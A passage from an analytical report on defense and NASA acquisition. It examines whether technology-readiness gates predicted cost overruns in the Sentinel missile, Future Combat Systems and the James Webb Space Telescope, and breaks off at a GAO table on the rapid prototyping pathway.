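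In the earliest available count, from 2023, GAO found that 3 of Sentinel's 18 critical technologies were mature, 14 were approaching maturity, and 1 was immature, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GAO's benchmark for a missile is TRL 7, so "approaching maturity" probably means TRL 6 and "immature" a lower level. If so, 17 of the 18 met the statute's requirement as it is usually read, and one did not, almost three years after the approval.

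That one technology does not prove that the official's 2020 certification was false. The program may have added it to the list after the approval, or assessors may have lowered its rating after more testing, as happened with the weather satellites described earlier. The official may also have granted a waiver. Sentinel would probably have failed a gate set at TRL 7, however, because only three technologies had reached that level by 2023 and a technology rarely becomes less mature with time.

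The program expected all 18 to be mature before production began, which it then planned for 2026. By January 2026, when GAO collected its latest data, the program had four mature technologies. The list had shrunk from 18 to 15 because officials wanted it to focus on technologies that needed maturing and to leave out large-scale engineering work. That fits the definition of a critical technology, but it means the list covers less of what could go wrong with Sentinel, where large-scale engineering turned out to be the expensive part.

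### The cost breach and the launch facilities

In January 2024, the Air Force notified Congress that Sentinel's cost growth had exceeded a limit set by the Nunn-McCurdy Act. The act requires the Defense Department to report large increases in a major program's cost per unit. The largest increases, called critical breaches, lead to a formal review of whether the program should continue.

*US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) puts the original estimate at about $77.7 billion and the projected cost at the time of the breach at about $160 billion. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) gives the Air Force's estimate as at least $141 billion and describes the actual cost as still uncertain. The increase over the original estimate is therefore about $63 billion (81 percent) using the lower figure and about $82 billion (106 percent) using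 the higher one.

The department decided in July 2024 that Sentinel was too important to national security to cancel. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment rescinded the program's Milestone B approval and its official cost and schedule baselines, and the Air Force began to restructure the program. The power to rescind had existed since 2008, but the cost breach led to its use here, and nobody had announced that a critical technology had failed.

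Most accounts trace the program's problems to its ground facilities. The Air Force had planned to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but later analysis showed that much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. Officials told Hadley (*Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, 2026) that the problems came from building these facilities, not from the missile. Losey likewise attributes the increase "largely" to silos and launch control centers.

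No public source breaks down the overrun in dollars. GAO examined the causes in an April 2025 report, but the report's distribution is restricted. If "largely" means more than half, the launch facilities account for over $30 billion of the increase, even using the lower estimate. This is only an inference from one word in a news article, and the true share could be far higher.

The officials' account also omits some of the deficiencies that led to the breach. GAO's 2026 snapshot lists several, including the unfinished design of the launch facility, the lack of an integrated master schedule (a single timetable that links all the work), and immature tools and processes for developing software. The last two would have caused trouble even if the old silos had been in perfect condition.

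A TRL could not have given much warning about the silos. Engineers have known how to build them since the early Cold War, so a silo would receive a high rating or, more likely, would not count as a critical technology. Even if an old silo needed a fresh rating because it would hold a new missile, a test of one refurbished silo would mainly show that the missile could be launched from it. The expensive problem was repairing 450 silos in varying condition, and predicting that cost required surveys and cost estimates.

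A separate clause of the 2020 rule required the official to determine in writing, with the agreement of the Pentagon's director of cost assessment, that the program had reasonable cost and schedule estimates. Sentinel passed that test as well, with a cost estimate about half the later one. The strict legal duty to vouch for the estimate gave officials a reason to check it, but didn't give them information about the condition of the silos.

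Sentinel is therefore weak evidence about the technology rule. Most of the extra cost arose outside the rule's scope, so the rule may have worked as intended and still had little effect on the overrun. The case is better evidence about Milestone B as a whole, because the official is supposed to consider cost, schedule and technology together before the government commits itself.

### Work without an approval

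The program continued after its approval was rescinded. *Delivering deterrence*, a February 2026 statement from the U.S. Air Force, describes the work done during the restructuring. Northrop Grumman completed a qualification test of the missile's first-stage motor in March 2025 and of its second-stage motor in July. In the fall, the program assembled its first complete three-stage missile for ground tests. Crews were also building permanent facilities at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, including the first of three new command centers.

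Some of this work suits a program without Milestone B approval. Motor tests reduce technical risk, and so does the prototype silo that the Air Force planned to start building in Utah that February. The silo will let engineers try out construction methods before using them in the missile fields. Permanent buildings are harder to reconcile with a gate, because they commit money to a system that officials have not yet approved for engineering development.

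The department had practical reasons not to halt everything. GAO reports that the delays may force the Air Force to operate Minuteman III through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. The Air Force fires several of these missiles each year to check that they still work, so it needs enough spare parts to continue the tests for another two decades. When a program has no acceptable substitute and its predecessor is wearing out, refusing approval can delay the program but is unlikely to end it. Everyone involved knows this, so the gate has less influence on their behavior.

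### Preparing for a second approval

The Air Force now expects Sentinel to reach its first operational capability in the early 2030s, rather than in 2029 as originally planned. In August 2025, the department put Sentinel and several other large programs under a single manager, General Dale White, who reports to the deputy secretary. The Air Force said the arrangement would reduce bureaucracy and speed up decisions. White has rejected the more cautious assessment in GAO's February report, telling Defense One (2026) that the report "does not reflect where we are today".

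The motor tests and a decision to build new silos give some support to White's confidence. The Air Force chose new construction in spring 2025 to avoid the unpredictable cost and danger of excavating and refitting hundreds of old structures, each of them different. But GAO's July 2026 assessment, which the Air Force reviewed before publication, still found substantial technical risk. Ground tests had shown problems in several missile components that could require changes to the design or to production. About 18 percent of the software was written, a share that had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to work on the requirements.

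Most of the critical technologies will also remain below TRL 7 at the planned approval. The program intends to demonstrate them in its first flight and in tests of the full system, which in 2025 it had scheduled for March 2028 and December 2030, respectively. The Air Force hopes to be close to putting the missile into service by the later date. The 11 technologies that fall short of GAO's benchmark don't necessarily breach the statute's standard, since many of them may have reached TRL 6. If any haven't, the official could still approve the program without a waiver under the 2024 wording.

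The Air Force has since changed the flight tests to learn about the missile sooner. The first flight was originally supposed to launch from a silo. Under the new plan, the first five flights will launch from a pad above ground, beginning in 2027, and the first silo launch will follow in the spring or early summer of 2030. Testing early with fewer requirements is sensible, but a pad launch does not reproduce the conditions inside a silo. It can raise the TRL of technologies that only have to work in flight, but those that depend on the silo will need a later test. The 2027 date is also not directly comparable with the old schedule, because the first flight is now an easier test.

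Cost is the other open question. Before granting a second approval, the official must consider whether the program has reasonable cost estimates, and Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new figures were not yet ready. The Air Force had said in 2025 that it would mostly build on its existing sites. In October 2026, according to Hadley, it began a supplementary environmental review and disclosed that up to 120 of the 450 new silos might stand on land it does not own. The location of about a quarter of the silos was therefore still undecided two months before the planned approval date. No second approval had become public by early December.

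## Future Combat Systems: approval with immature technology

Most of Sentinel's overrun came from construction, which TRLs do not rate. Future Combat Systems, an Army program of the 2000s, is a better test of the technology condition at Milestone B because its whole design depended on unproven technology. In May 2003, the Defense Department approved it for engineering development with only 7 of its 31 critical technologies at TRL 6, and the officials who made that decision had the ratings. The department cancelled the program six years later.

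### Information in place of armor

At the end of the 1990s, the Army's heavy forces took too long to reach a distant war, and its light forces lacked firepower once they arrived. General Eric Shinseki, then the Army's chief of staff, wanted a brigade that could deploy anywhere in the world within 96 hours and fight as soon as it landed. Its vehicles would each weigh about 20 tons, light enough for a C-130 transport aircraft to carry, but the brigade had to be as lethal and as hard to destroy as the existing heavy force.

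Future Combat Systems was the largest and most ambitious acquisition program the Army had ever planned, according to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned after the program was cancelled. The program covered 18 systems and a wireless network to connect them. The systems included eight manned vehicles, four classes of drone, ground robots, sensors and a missile launcher. The Army planned to equip 15 brigades, about a third of its active force, by 2020.

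A 20-ton vehicle can't carry the armor of a heavy tank, so the Army planned to protect crews by locating enemy forces first. Drones and sensors would find them, and the network would direct fire at them before they came within range. If an enemy still fired, an active protection system on the vehicle would intercept the round. The vehicles therefore needed both the network and the interceptors to meet their basic requirement for survival.

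Much of this technology was a long way from use. The network had to run on moving radios, without fixed towers or cables, and scientists did not yet know how much data such a network could carry as it grew. In 2006, three years after the approval, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a program to investigate those limits. The radios came from a separate program, the Joint Tactical Radio System. The Army named it as the primary radio in its requirements, which discouraged anyone from studying alternatives.

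GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) reported that 157 outside systems had to be developed in step with the program, which also required an estimated 34 million lines of software. An internal study found that the planned brigade needed ten times more bandwidth than was available.

### The decision of May 2003

Program staff and the lead contractor, Boeing, surveyed more than 700 technologies and identified 31 as critical. GAO's *Issues Facing the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2003) lists 7 of these at TRL 6, 10 between TRL 5 and TRL 6, 10 at TRL 5, and 4 below TRL 5. The count of seven may be too high, because it could include technologies that qualified only because they had their own funded engineering programs. GAO called the assessment itself transparent and "a clear confrontation of technical challenges".

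An independent team of senior experts then reviewed the ratings for the Army and confirmed them. The team also concluded that the ratings supported entry into engineering development and that the plans for reducing the risks were reasonable. Accurate ratings weren't enough to justify that conclusion, which also depended on a judgment that the Army could finish maturing two dozen technologies while it designed the systems that would use them. The Pentagon's research directorate concurred, but "with caution".

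Most of the technologies were below the department's own minimum of TRL 6, but Congress did not pass the certification law until 2006.

In April 2003, GAO briefed congressional staff and defense officials on three ways to proceed with less risk. The Army could mature the key technologies first, or it could demonstrate the hardest ones, such as the network. Alternatively, the Defense Department could approve the overall architecture and let each system into engineering development when it was ready. GAO acknowledged that the first two options could delay fielding and that the third could make it harder to keep the systems working as a whole.

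The under secretary of defense for acquisition approved the program on May 17 anyway, subject to 14 action items. The research directorate also required detailed plans for reducing the risk in the 24 technologies below TRL 6. A full review in November 2004 was supposed to decide whether the program could continue. The Army accepted technologies below TRL 6 if it expected them to reach that level by the critical design review, then scheduled for July 2006.

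Army officials later acknowledged to GAO that the program had not really been ready. They said approval was necessary to create "irreversible momentum", which Army leaders thought they needed to change the service's culture. That reason applied whatever the TRLs were. It also conflicted with the plan for a later review, which could work as a gate only if the program was still reversible.

The review slipped to June 2005 after the Army restructured the program in 2004. Independent experts rated the technologies again, but officials told RAND that the review was administrative because the Milestone B decision had already been made. RAND found that the review did not reconsider the immature technology (below TRL 6) that the department had accepted in 2003, so it did not serve as a second gate. The new schedule also moved the critical design review to August 2010, which gave the technologies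 four more years to reach TRL 6.

### The ratings from 2003 to 2009

RAND's study lists the independent reviewers' ratings for each technology, which allow a count of how many had reached TRL 6.

| Date | Technologies rated | At TRL 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2003 | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| Autumn 2004 | 55 | 13 | 24% |
| March 2005 | 49 | 15 | 31% |
| Early 2009 | 44 | 36 | 82% |

The list grew in 2004 because the program divided broad technologies into narrower ones that were easier to track. It later shrank, mainly because the program removed ten technologies, including a device for making water from engine exhaust. Removing weak technologies can raise the share at TRL 6 without any progress, but this explains little of the later improvement. With the 2009 list, 12 of 44 technologies (27 percent) would have been at TRL 6 in 2004.

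The technologies matured much later than the Army had forecast. In early 2004, the Army expected 58 percent of the critical technologies to reach TRL 6 by that November and 95 percent by July 2006. The reviewers found that 24 percent had reached it by the autumn of 2004 and only 82 percent by 2009. Part of the gap may be due to who rated the technologies. The program manager had rated all eight technologies that fell short in 2009 at TRL 6 the year before, but the reviewers rated them at TRL 5.

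Some ratings went down. The active protection system fell from TRL 6 in 2004 to between TRL 4 and TRL 5 in 2005, when the program switched to a less developed design. The reviewers did not rate it at TRL 6 again until 2009.

GAO applied its stricter standard, TRL 7, and warned Congress throughout this period. In 2004, it said that about 75 percent of the program's technologies had been immature at the start. GAO described these as below TRL 7, but the figure matches the 24 of 31 technologies that were below TRL 6, so the share below TRL 7 was probably higher. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that the program still lacked the knowledge it should have had before engineering development began. Route Fifty's *GAO expresses doubts about FCS path* (2007) reported that by March 2007 GAO saw "tangible progress" in technology but repeated that all the key technologies should have been mature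 in 2003.

In the best-known finding, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reported that 42 of the 44 critical technologies had not reached the maturity expected at the start of the program. This is compatible with the reviewers' count a year later, which used TRL 6 as the threshold instead of TRL 7.

### Weight, requirements, schedule and cost

The vehicles' weight grew by at least 50 percent during engineering development, but the Army never formally gave up the C-130 requirement. It kept the 19-ton limit for a vehicle as loaded for flight, and relaxed less important requirements to stay within it. Meanwhile, it repeatedly raised the limit for a fully equipped vehicle, which would be too heavy for the aircraft. Crews would therefore have had to finish equipping their vehicles after landing, instead of driving off the aircraft ready to fight as originally intended.

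Immature technology was probably one cause of this growth, along with the roadside bombs in Iraq, which led the Army to order V-shaped hulls. The interceptors for the active protection system were much larger, more complex and more expensive than planned, and engineers found it almost impossible to fit them on the vehicle.

For years, the Army kept a battery requirement that no available technology could meet. It wanted a parked vehicle to run its sensors and radios for eight hours with the engine off. This equipment drew 50 to 70 kilowatts, so the battery had to supply at least 400 kilowatt-hours (50 × 8). The battery that fit in the vehicle had about 2 kilowatt-hours of usable energy, enough for about two minutes.

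The 2003 assessment had nevertheless rated the battery technology at TRL 5, assuming that lithium-ion cells would meet the requirement. By 2009, the technology had reached TRL 6, but the vehicle still couldn't meet the requirement. None of the readiness assessments mentioned the shortfall, and some program officials told RAND that it was not widely known. The ratings correctly indicated that the program's technology as a whole was immature, but they understated the battery problem.

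Poor understanding of the technology also made the requirements unstable. Many had no minimum values in the first version because their writers did not know what was achievable, and engineers still faced major changes more than two years after Milestone B. The Army gradually relaxed its requirements for combining intelligence from different sensors, although the crews' safety depended on that information. A full brigade needed 81 radios, but in tests in 2009 and 2010 a network of about 30 was hard to set up, carried little data and failed to deliver many messages.

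The 2004 restructuring delayed the first operational unit from December 2010 to December 2014. A new baseline in November 2005 raised the estimated cost of development and procurement from $77.8 billion to $120.2 billion in 2003 dollars, an increase of 54 percent. The increase did not count as a breach of the Nunn-McCurdy Act because the department had reset the baseline.

Immature technology probably explains only part of that increase. The program office attributed at least 90 percent of it to changes the Army had made, such as restoring systems it had earlier deferred. Among the causes the office listed, the longer schedule and the extra experiments and maturation work are most clearly connected to immature technology, and they account for 48 percent of the growth in research and development costs, or about $4 billion. The program office had an interest in presenting cost growth as a deliberate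 choice, so immature technology may have caused more of the growth than this.

The department also had an early warning about cost. In April 2003, the Pentagon's independent cost analysts estimated research and development at $24.8 billion, but the baseline approved the next month allowed $18.1 billion. The 2005 baseline raised that amount to $26.7 billion, although by then the program included more systems.

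### The case for developing everything together

The Army's leaders believed that working on all the elements at once offered "the best opportunity for synergy", according to Nextgov's *Army, GAO clash on FCS* (2004). This approach has a sound engineering argument behind it, because a vehicle's weight, its protection and the quality of its information affect one another, and finishing one part in isolation can force a bad choice on the others. GAO agreed that designing the systems within a common architecture was better than building them separately and connecting them afterwards. RAND also endorsed planning at the brigade level.

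The argument is a good reason to design the parts together, but not to begin engineering development before the critical technologies worked. Engineers need to know what a radio or battery can do before they can trade it off against armor. The Army often lacked that knowledge, and its organization sometimes made the problem worse. For several years, managers of the radio program and a related network program barred their engineers from talking to colleagues on Future Combat Systems, for fear that news of technical problems would get out.

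Close coupling also made later changes harder. In 2007 the Army cut four systems to save money, including a drone that marked targets for guided munitions. A smaller drone that soldiers carried on their backs took over the job, and it then needed more fuel and became heavier.

An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defended the program, telling SpaceNews that the B-29 bomber and the SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft had also run into major problems in development but had proved valuable in the end. These examples show that a troubled program can succeed, but two successes chosen in hindsight are little evidence of how likely that is.

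A better defense is that the program was never fairly tested, although reviewers' ratings were already far below the Army's forecast in September 2004, before the first fiscal year of budget cuts began. Congress cut the program's budget in fiscal years 2005 through 2007, and the Army changed its contents twice. Most of the technologies did reach TRL 6 eventually, and nobody can know how the program would have done without these disruptions.

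### Cancellation in 2009

None of the eight manned vehicles entered service. Seven got no further than a preliminary design review, and the eighth, a mobile cannon, reached the prototype stage, with five built. The department moved some of the smaller equipment, including a ground robot, into a follow-on program.

Published totals for government spending on the program differ. The Army had allocated about $22 billion to the program for fiscal years 2004 through 2009, according to GAO. Actual spending was probably lower, because Congress cut the budget and the planned start of production slipped by years.

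RAND judged the Army's intent "largely correct" but the program far too complex for the Army and Boeing to manage, because its scope was enormous and it relied on immature technology (below TRL 6) that was being developed at the same time as the systems. RAND attributed part of the trouble to the period before Milestone B, when the Army halved the time for writing requirements and did little technical analysis of them. Program officials also told RAND that the independent review teams too often lacked the expertise, objectivity or standing to influence the program. This may help explain why the reviewers in 2003 confirmed such low ratings and still supported approval.

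The contract did little to correct the problem. Boeing could earn a performance fee for completing events such as design reviews, regardless of how well the product performed. Boeing earned every fee available before the 2009 restructuring.

Mature technology might not have saved the program either. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan showed that no achievable level of battlefield information could replace physical protection, so a prototype network could have passed every test for TRL 6 and still left troops vulnerable to roadside bombs. The Army was slow to change its plans in response to the wars.

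According to GAO's April 2010 *Defense Acquisitions* testimony, the department also approved a first production lot of the follow-on program's equipment while acknowledging that the equipment was unreliable and did not perform as required. GAO attributed the decision to the department's emphasis on getting new capabilities to combat units quickly.

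## The James Webb Space Telescope and NASA's rule for technology maturity

Future Combat Systems entered engineering development with most of its critical technologies below TRL 6. NASA approved the James Webb Space Telescope for development five years later, when all ten of its critical technologies had reached TRL 6. An independent team had checked the evidence for this more than a year before the approval. The telescope's cost still roughly doubled afterward, and it launched seven and a half years late.

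### NASA's rule and who checks it

NASA expects a project to bring its critical technologies to TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, an examination of the design before detailed work begins. At the next step, key decision point C, senior officials decide whether the project may enter development, and the agency commits to a cost and a launch date. This is NASA's counterpart to Milestone B. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), NASA's associate administrator decides for projects above $2 billion, and lower-ranking officials decide for cheaper ones. In a presentation on technology development, NASA (2023) described the work after TRL 6 as "standard engineering", in which engineers build a test unit and then the unit that flies.

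NASA's rule is agency policy, not law, and it does not set a fixed TRL. In *NASA Systems Engineering Processes and Requirements*, NASA (2023) asks at the design review whether any new technology "has been developed to an adequate state of readiness" or has workable backups. GAO, which accepts TRL 6 for space projects, considers NASA's policy consistent with its own advice. But NASA also tells projects to adapt the policy's requirements to their size, complexity and acceptable risk. The version in force when NASA approved Webb made completed technology development a condition of approval, but that clause did not specify a TRL. Webb's managers chose TRL 6 as their target.

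Project staff rate their own technologies, and NASA guidance calls for the final assessment just before the design review. A standing review board of outside experts then examines the whole project and advises the officials who decide, but its advice isn't binding.

The power and propulsion module for Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit, shows how flexible the rule can be. None of the module's nine critical technologies had reached TRL 6 at its design review in November 2021, according to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024). NASA set a cost baseline for the first part of the station in December 2023, and a month later two of the nine were still below TRL 6.

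Congress has imposed stricter rules on cost. NASA must notify Congress if a project's development cost is likely to exceed its baseline by 15 percent or more. If the overrun is above 30 percent, the project must stop spending after a set period unless Congress reauthorizes it.

### Ten new technologies

Webb observes faint infrared light. Warm objects also emit infrared, so its designers needed to keep the mirrors at about 50 kelvin (−223°C) to limit the telescope's own glow. They also wanted a mirror 6.5 meters across, which had to unfold in space. *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Technology Discussion For APPEL Forum* (Decker, 2008) lists the ten technologies that the mission required. Decker was the program's deputy manager at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which ran the project.

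| Critical technology | What Webb needed |
|---|---|
| Primary mirror | Lightweight segments that work below 50 kelvin and survive a launch |
| Large cryogenic structure | A frame that holds the mirror segments steady in extreme cold |
| Wavefront sensing and control | Software that aligns the segments using images from the telescope's own camera |
| Sunshield membrane | A thin coated film that absorbs little solar heat and doesn't build up static charge |
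| Near-infrared detectors | Low-noise detectors with 2,048 × 2,048 pixels |
| Mid-infrared detectors | Detectors with 16 times as many pixels as those on the earlier Spitzer telescope |
| Detector control chip | A chip that digitizes signals close to the cold detectors, so that faint analog signals don't have to travel 4 meters |
| Cryocooler | A long-lived mechanical cooler that reaches about 6 kelvin more than 10 meters from its first cooling stage |
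| Microshutters | Tiny shutters that let one instrument study up to 100 objects at once |
| Heat switch | A link between the instruments and their radiator that can disconnect at any temperature |

NASA began work on the mirror in 1999 with studies from five companies, and in September 2003 it chose beryllium over glass, partly because of how beryllium behaves in the cold. Earlier prototypes had not shown that a complete mirror segment could survive a launch, so the project subjected a fully assembled segment to launch loads as part of its TRL 6 testing.

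Engineers built a section of the frame representing a sixth of the flight structure and cooled it at a NASA center in Alabama to find out whether it stayed as stable as their models predicted. Northrop Grumman, the prime contractor, announced in *James Webb Space Telescope Mirror Backplane Prototype* (2007) that the results met the criteria for TRL 6. The team tested the alignment software on a working one-sixth-scale model of the telescope with all 18 mirror segments. The software had to align the real telescope's segments to within 0.1 micrometer, according to SPIE's *James Webb Space Telescope optical technology milestones achieved*.

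These tests were demanding, but each covered only one technology. In the entry for the sunshield, Decker describes the film and its coating but not the machinery that would unfold five layers of it in space.

### The technology review of 2007

NASA originally planned to decide on Webb's development in January 2007. A 2006 replan moved the decision to July 2008, but the project asked for an independent review of its technologies on the original date. The review team met in late January 2007 and, according to Decker, confirmed in its April report that all ten technologies had reached TRL 6.

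Published accounts differ on whether the cryocooler had reached TRL 6. One version of Northrop Grumman's *NASA Review Board Validates New Technologies* lists nine technologies at that level and the cryocooler as several months away. The version in Space Daily's *NASA Review Board Validates New Technologies On James Webb Space Telescope* (2007) lists all ten at TRL 6. The cryocooler may have reached it between the January meeting and the April report. Even if it took several months longer, it would have been ready well before the July 2008 decision.

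By then the ratings were more than a year old, and GAO's experts consider a rating useful for six months at most. However, the same review team, now called the standing review board, met again in March and April 2008 and judged the project's design reviews successful.

Separating the technology review from the approval probably made the review more useful. If a technology had failed in January 2007, the project would have had 18 months to fix it without missing the milestone. The Army's later review of Future Combat Systems came after the approval, when it could change little.

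Reaching TRL 6 was expensive. The project spent more than $1.5 billion over more than six years before its approval, and several technologies took longer and cost more than planned. NASA set Webb's baseline after most of this work was done, so later figures for cost growth don't include these overruns. One effect of a technology gate is to move such overruns to a stage before the agency has committed to a price.

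### A budget that could not work

In July 2008, NASA committed to launching Webb in June 2014 at a total cost of nearly $5 billion. Its leaders believed they had a 70 percent chance of success. Two years later, a senator's request for an inquiry led NASA to appoint the Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010), which concluded that the project never had a chance of meeting either target. It blamed budgeting and management, and called the technical work "commendable and often excellent".

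The project had not built a new cost estimate from its individual tasks before the approval, and its budget left out problems that managers already knew about. The reserves for unexpected problems were also badly timed. Goddard's policy was to hold at least 25 percent in reserve each year, but Webb had 17 percent for fiscal year 2009 and more than 90 percent for each year from 2011 to 2013. When problems arose in the early years, managers postponed other work to stay within the annual budget. The panel estimated that postponed work typically cost two or three times as much because other tasks depended on it. Paying for that work used up money meant for later years.

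NASA had a warning, as the Defense Department had with Future Combat Systems. NASA's independent cost office had estimated the cost at $643 million above the approved baseline. Even that implied a total of only about $5.6 billion, well short of the panel's $6.5 billion. After the approval, the program's reports rated its cost status "red" in seven of nine quarters. NASA's leaders thought the contractor was failing to control costs and didn't recognize that the baseline itself was wrong.

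In the same review process, the reviewers had therefore judged the technology well but the cost poorly. They had prototype results for the technology but only a forecast for the cost, and nobody at NASA headquarters was responsible for scrutinizing that forecast.

Concentrating on new technology may also have done some harm. Managers delayed the spacecraft, the more conventional part that carries the telescope and supplies its power and propulsion, while they worked on harder problems. In October 2010, the spacecraft's critical design review was still months away, and the panel expected that the spacecraft's engineers would have to accommodate problems created elsewhere in the project. The panel saw the delay as another case of postponing work for lack of money, so the technology rule was at most part of the cause.

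### Valves, wiring and loose fasteners

NASA set a new baseline in 2011, which planned for a launch in October 2018 and a development cost of $8 billion. NASA kept that launch date until September 2017. By June 2018, three delays had moved the launch to March 2021, as The Space Review recounted. By then, NASA had appointed an independent review board under Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive. NASA published the board's report with its own responses (NASA, 2018).

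Young told the House Science Committee in 2018 that the 29-month delay had five causes: human errors, undetected defects, inexperience with parts such as the sunshield, excessive optimism and the complexity of the system. The delay added about $1 billion to the cost, and Popular Science's *Blame loose screws and ‘excessive optimism’ for the latest delay* attributes about $600 million of that to human errors.

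Some of the errors were simple. Workers cleaned the propulsion valves with an unsuitable solvent because nobody had asked the manufacturer which one to use. They then had to take the valves off the spacecraft, repair or replace them, and put them back. In another case, a technician misread a procedure and wired a test so that it sent too much voltage into some sensors. The inspector had accepted the technician's word that the wiring was right.

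The most expensive of these errors may have involved lock nuts on the sunshield covers. Workers tightened the nuts only until they were flush with the ends of the bolts, to keep the fasteners from snagging the film, and as a result the nuts did not lock. After a test that simulated launch noise, engineers found loose hardware in the spacecraft. The board's analysis gave the telescope a 70 percent chance of launching by August 2020 without this problem, and the same chance of launching by March 2021 with it. At the project's spending rate of $34.7 million a month, the seven-month delay would cost about $240 million.

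TRLs could not have predicted the valve or wiring errors, which involved ordinary parts. The integration readiness scales described earlier might have drawn attention to the connections between parts, but not to a technician's choice of solvent. Small mistakes were expensive because so much of the observatory was already assembled. The board observed that a minor error during integration and testing could cause months of delay and add tens of millions of dollars to Webb's cost.

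The sunshield is a more awkward case for the technology gate. The film tore during tests, parts of it snagged, and the first practice deployment took longer than planned. The film had passed TRL 6 as a material, but this didn't show how a complete sunshield would behave when technicians folded and unfolded it. If the project had listed the whole deployable sunshield as a critical technology, TRL 6 would have required a representative prototype, which might have exposed some of these problems before 2008. The board still considered deployment the riskiest event after launch, partly because nobody could fully test it on the ground.

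By contrast, the combined telescope and instruments, which contained most of the ten technologies, showed no performance problems in end-to-end testing. This is the best evidence that the early work succeeded. But the tests can't show how much money that work saved, because nobody knows what Webb would have cost if NASA had approved it with immature technology (below TRL 6).

The table gives the expected launch date and cost at each stage.

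| Date | Event | Launch date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | NASA approves development | June 2014 | Nearly $5 billion in total |
| October 2010 | Independent panel's estimate | September 2015 at the earliest | About $6.5 billion in total |
| 2011 | New baseline | October 2018 | $8 billion for development |
| June 2018 | Replan | March 2021 | $9.66 billion in total, including $8.8 billion for development |
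| December 2021 | Launch | December 25, 2021 | About $10 billion in total |

SpacePolicyOnline's *Much-Delayed James Webb Space Telescope Gets Delayed Yet Again* reported that the 2018 increase pushed development costs over Congress's $8 billion limit, so the project needed a new authorization. By then NASA had already built most of the observatory, and the review board supported finishing it. As with Sentinel, a cost limit reached late could force a public decision but was unlikely to stop the program.

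Webb's history suggests that the technology gate largely removed immature technology as a cause of overruns. The gate did not address an unrealistic budget or careless assembly, which were enough to double the cost.

### Technology and cost across NASA's projects

Most of NASA's major projects, those expected to cost more than $250 million, now meet the TRL 6 standard. In GAO's 2024 assessment, 11 projects past their design review reported critical technologies, and 9 of them had brought these technologies to TRL 6 by that review. Results had been similar since 2021. The projects rated themselves, so these ratings are weaker evidence than the independent review of Webb.

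The combined cost overrun of projects in the portfolio fell from $7.6 billion in 2023 to $4.4 billion in 2024, while technology maturity barely changed. The overrun fell mainly because two projects, a Moon rocket and its ground systems, finished development and left the portfolio. They had accounted for $3.6 billion of the 2023 total. Overruns in the rest of the portfolio grew slightly, from about $4.0 billion to $4.4 billion. By July 2026 the total was nearly $4.7 billion.

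A few very large projects dominate these totals. The Orion crew capsule alone accounted for almost 75 percent of the combined overrun in 2026. GAO attributed Orion's new baseline in 2021 to factors including the pandemic, added features and problems with a European-built module. GAO's *NASA* (2025) examined 53 projects that had finished development or reached its last phase since 2009, and found that 30 had stayed below the 15 percent reporting threshold. Three projects connected with Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, produced almost half of all the overruns. The share of projects at TRL 6 counts a small satellite the same as Orion, so that share could rise a lot without much effect on the total overrun.

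Comparing individual projects would be a better test, but only two of the 11 missed the standard. One was the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, whose last critical technology reached TRL 6 more than two years after the design review. In 2024, its managers expected to exceed the development baseline by just over 12 percent, a much smaller overrun than Webb's, although Webb had met the standard. The other was the Gateway module. NASA paused work on Gateway in 2026 because its plans for the Moon changed, so the module's final cost may never provide a fair comparison. GAO maintains, based on its earlier work, that immature technology (below TRL 6) contributes to overruns, but these two cases are too few to confirm or contradict that.

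GAO's 2025 and 2026 assessments no longer list technology maturity among their objectives. The 2026 edition instead examines staffing, after NASA lost about 4,000 employees, nearly 22 percent of its civil servants, in 2025. Of the 36 major projects, 25 reported effects from the cuts. The 2018 board found that Webb had too few experienced people to staff the later shifts during assembly and testing. A project can have that problem even if all its critical technologies are at TRL 6.

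## The rapid prototyping pathway, which does not require mature technology

Some of the Defense Department's most expensive new programs now start on a pathway that has no check like Milestone B or NASA's key decision point C. Congress created this pathway, the middle tier of acquisition, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2016 to make programs faster and more flexible. A program can use it for rapid prototyping, which should produce a prototype that works in the field, or for rapid fielding, which should put a proven design into production. Each is supposed to take no more than five years.

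In its July 2026 assessment, GAO reviewed 23 current middle-tier programs with a combined cost of at least $49 billion, nearly half of it for Space Force programs. The total is small compared with the $2.4 trillion the department plans to spend on its costliest weapons, but it excludes the follow-on work that many of the middle-tier programs plan.

### How programs avoid Milestone B

US law excludes middle-tier efforts from the definition of a major defense acquisition program, however much they cost, and 14 of the 23 programs exceed the cost threshold for that category. A program on the pathway is therefore exempt from both the Milestone B technology rule and the legal requirement for an independent technical risk assessment (ITRA). *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* attributes the pathway's speed to two further exemptions, from the military's joint process for setting requirements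 and from the department's standard acquisition procedures.

Some rapid prototyping programs reach the gate later, when they move to the ordinary route at Milestone B, but by then the department may have spent five years on the design. Others can put a weapon into service without passing Milestone B. The Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike, a missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound, went from rapid prototyping to rapid fielding, and the Navy intends to have it on a destroyer by 2027. It plans to run the program as a major defense acquisition program only in a later phase, when it adapts the missile for submarines.

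The department's policy for the pathway, last amended in November 2024, sets no minimum TRL. It describes the pathway as suitable for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years, and as unsuitable for programs that mainly develop technology. But it lets programs use the pathway to mature a capability before moving to another one. The manager of the imaginary missile-warning system could cite that provision to bring in a laser at TRL 4, or could predict that the laser would be ready in time. Eligibility therefore depends on a forecast, like the one the Army relied on for Future Combat Systems.

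### GAO's count

In response to a GAO questionnaire, each current program listed its critical technologies, gave their TRLs and predicted their TRLs at the end of the effort. For programs that had already left the pathway, GAO took the starting TRLs from its earlier assessments and then examined the programs' outcomes. The main results cover different groups of programs.

| Finding | Programs |
|---|---|
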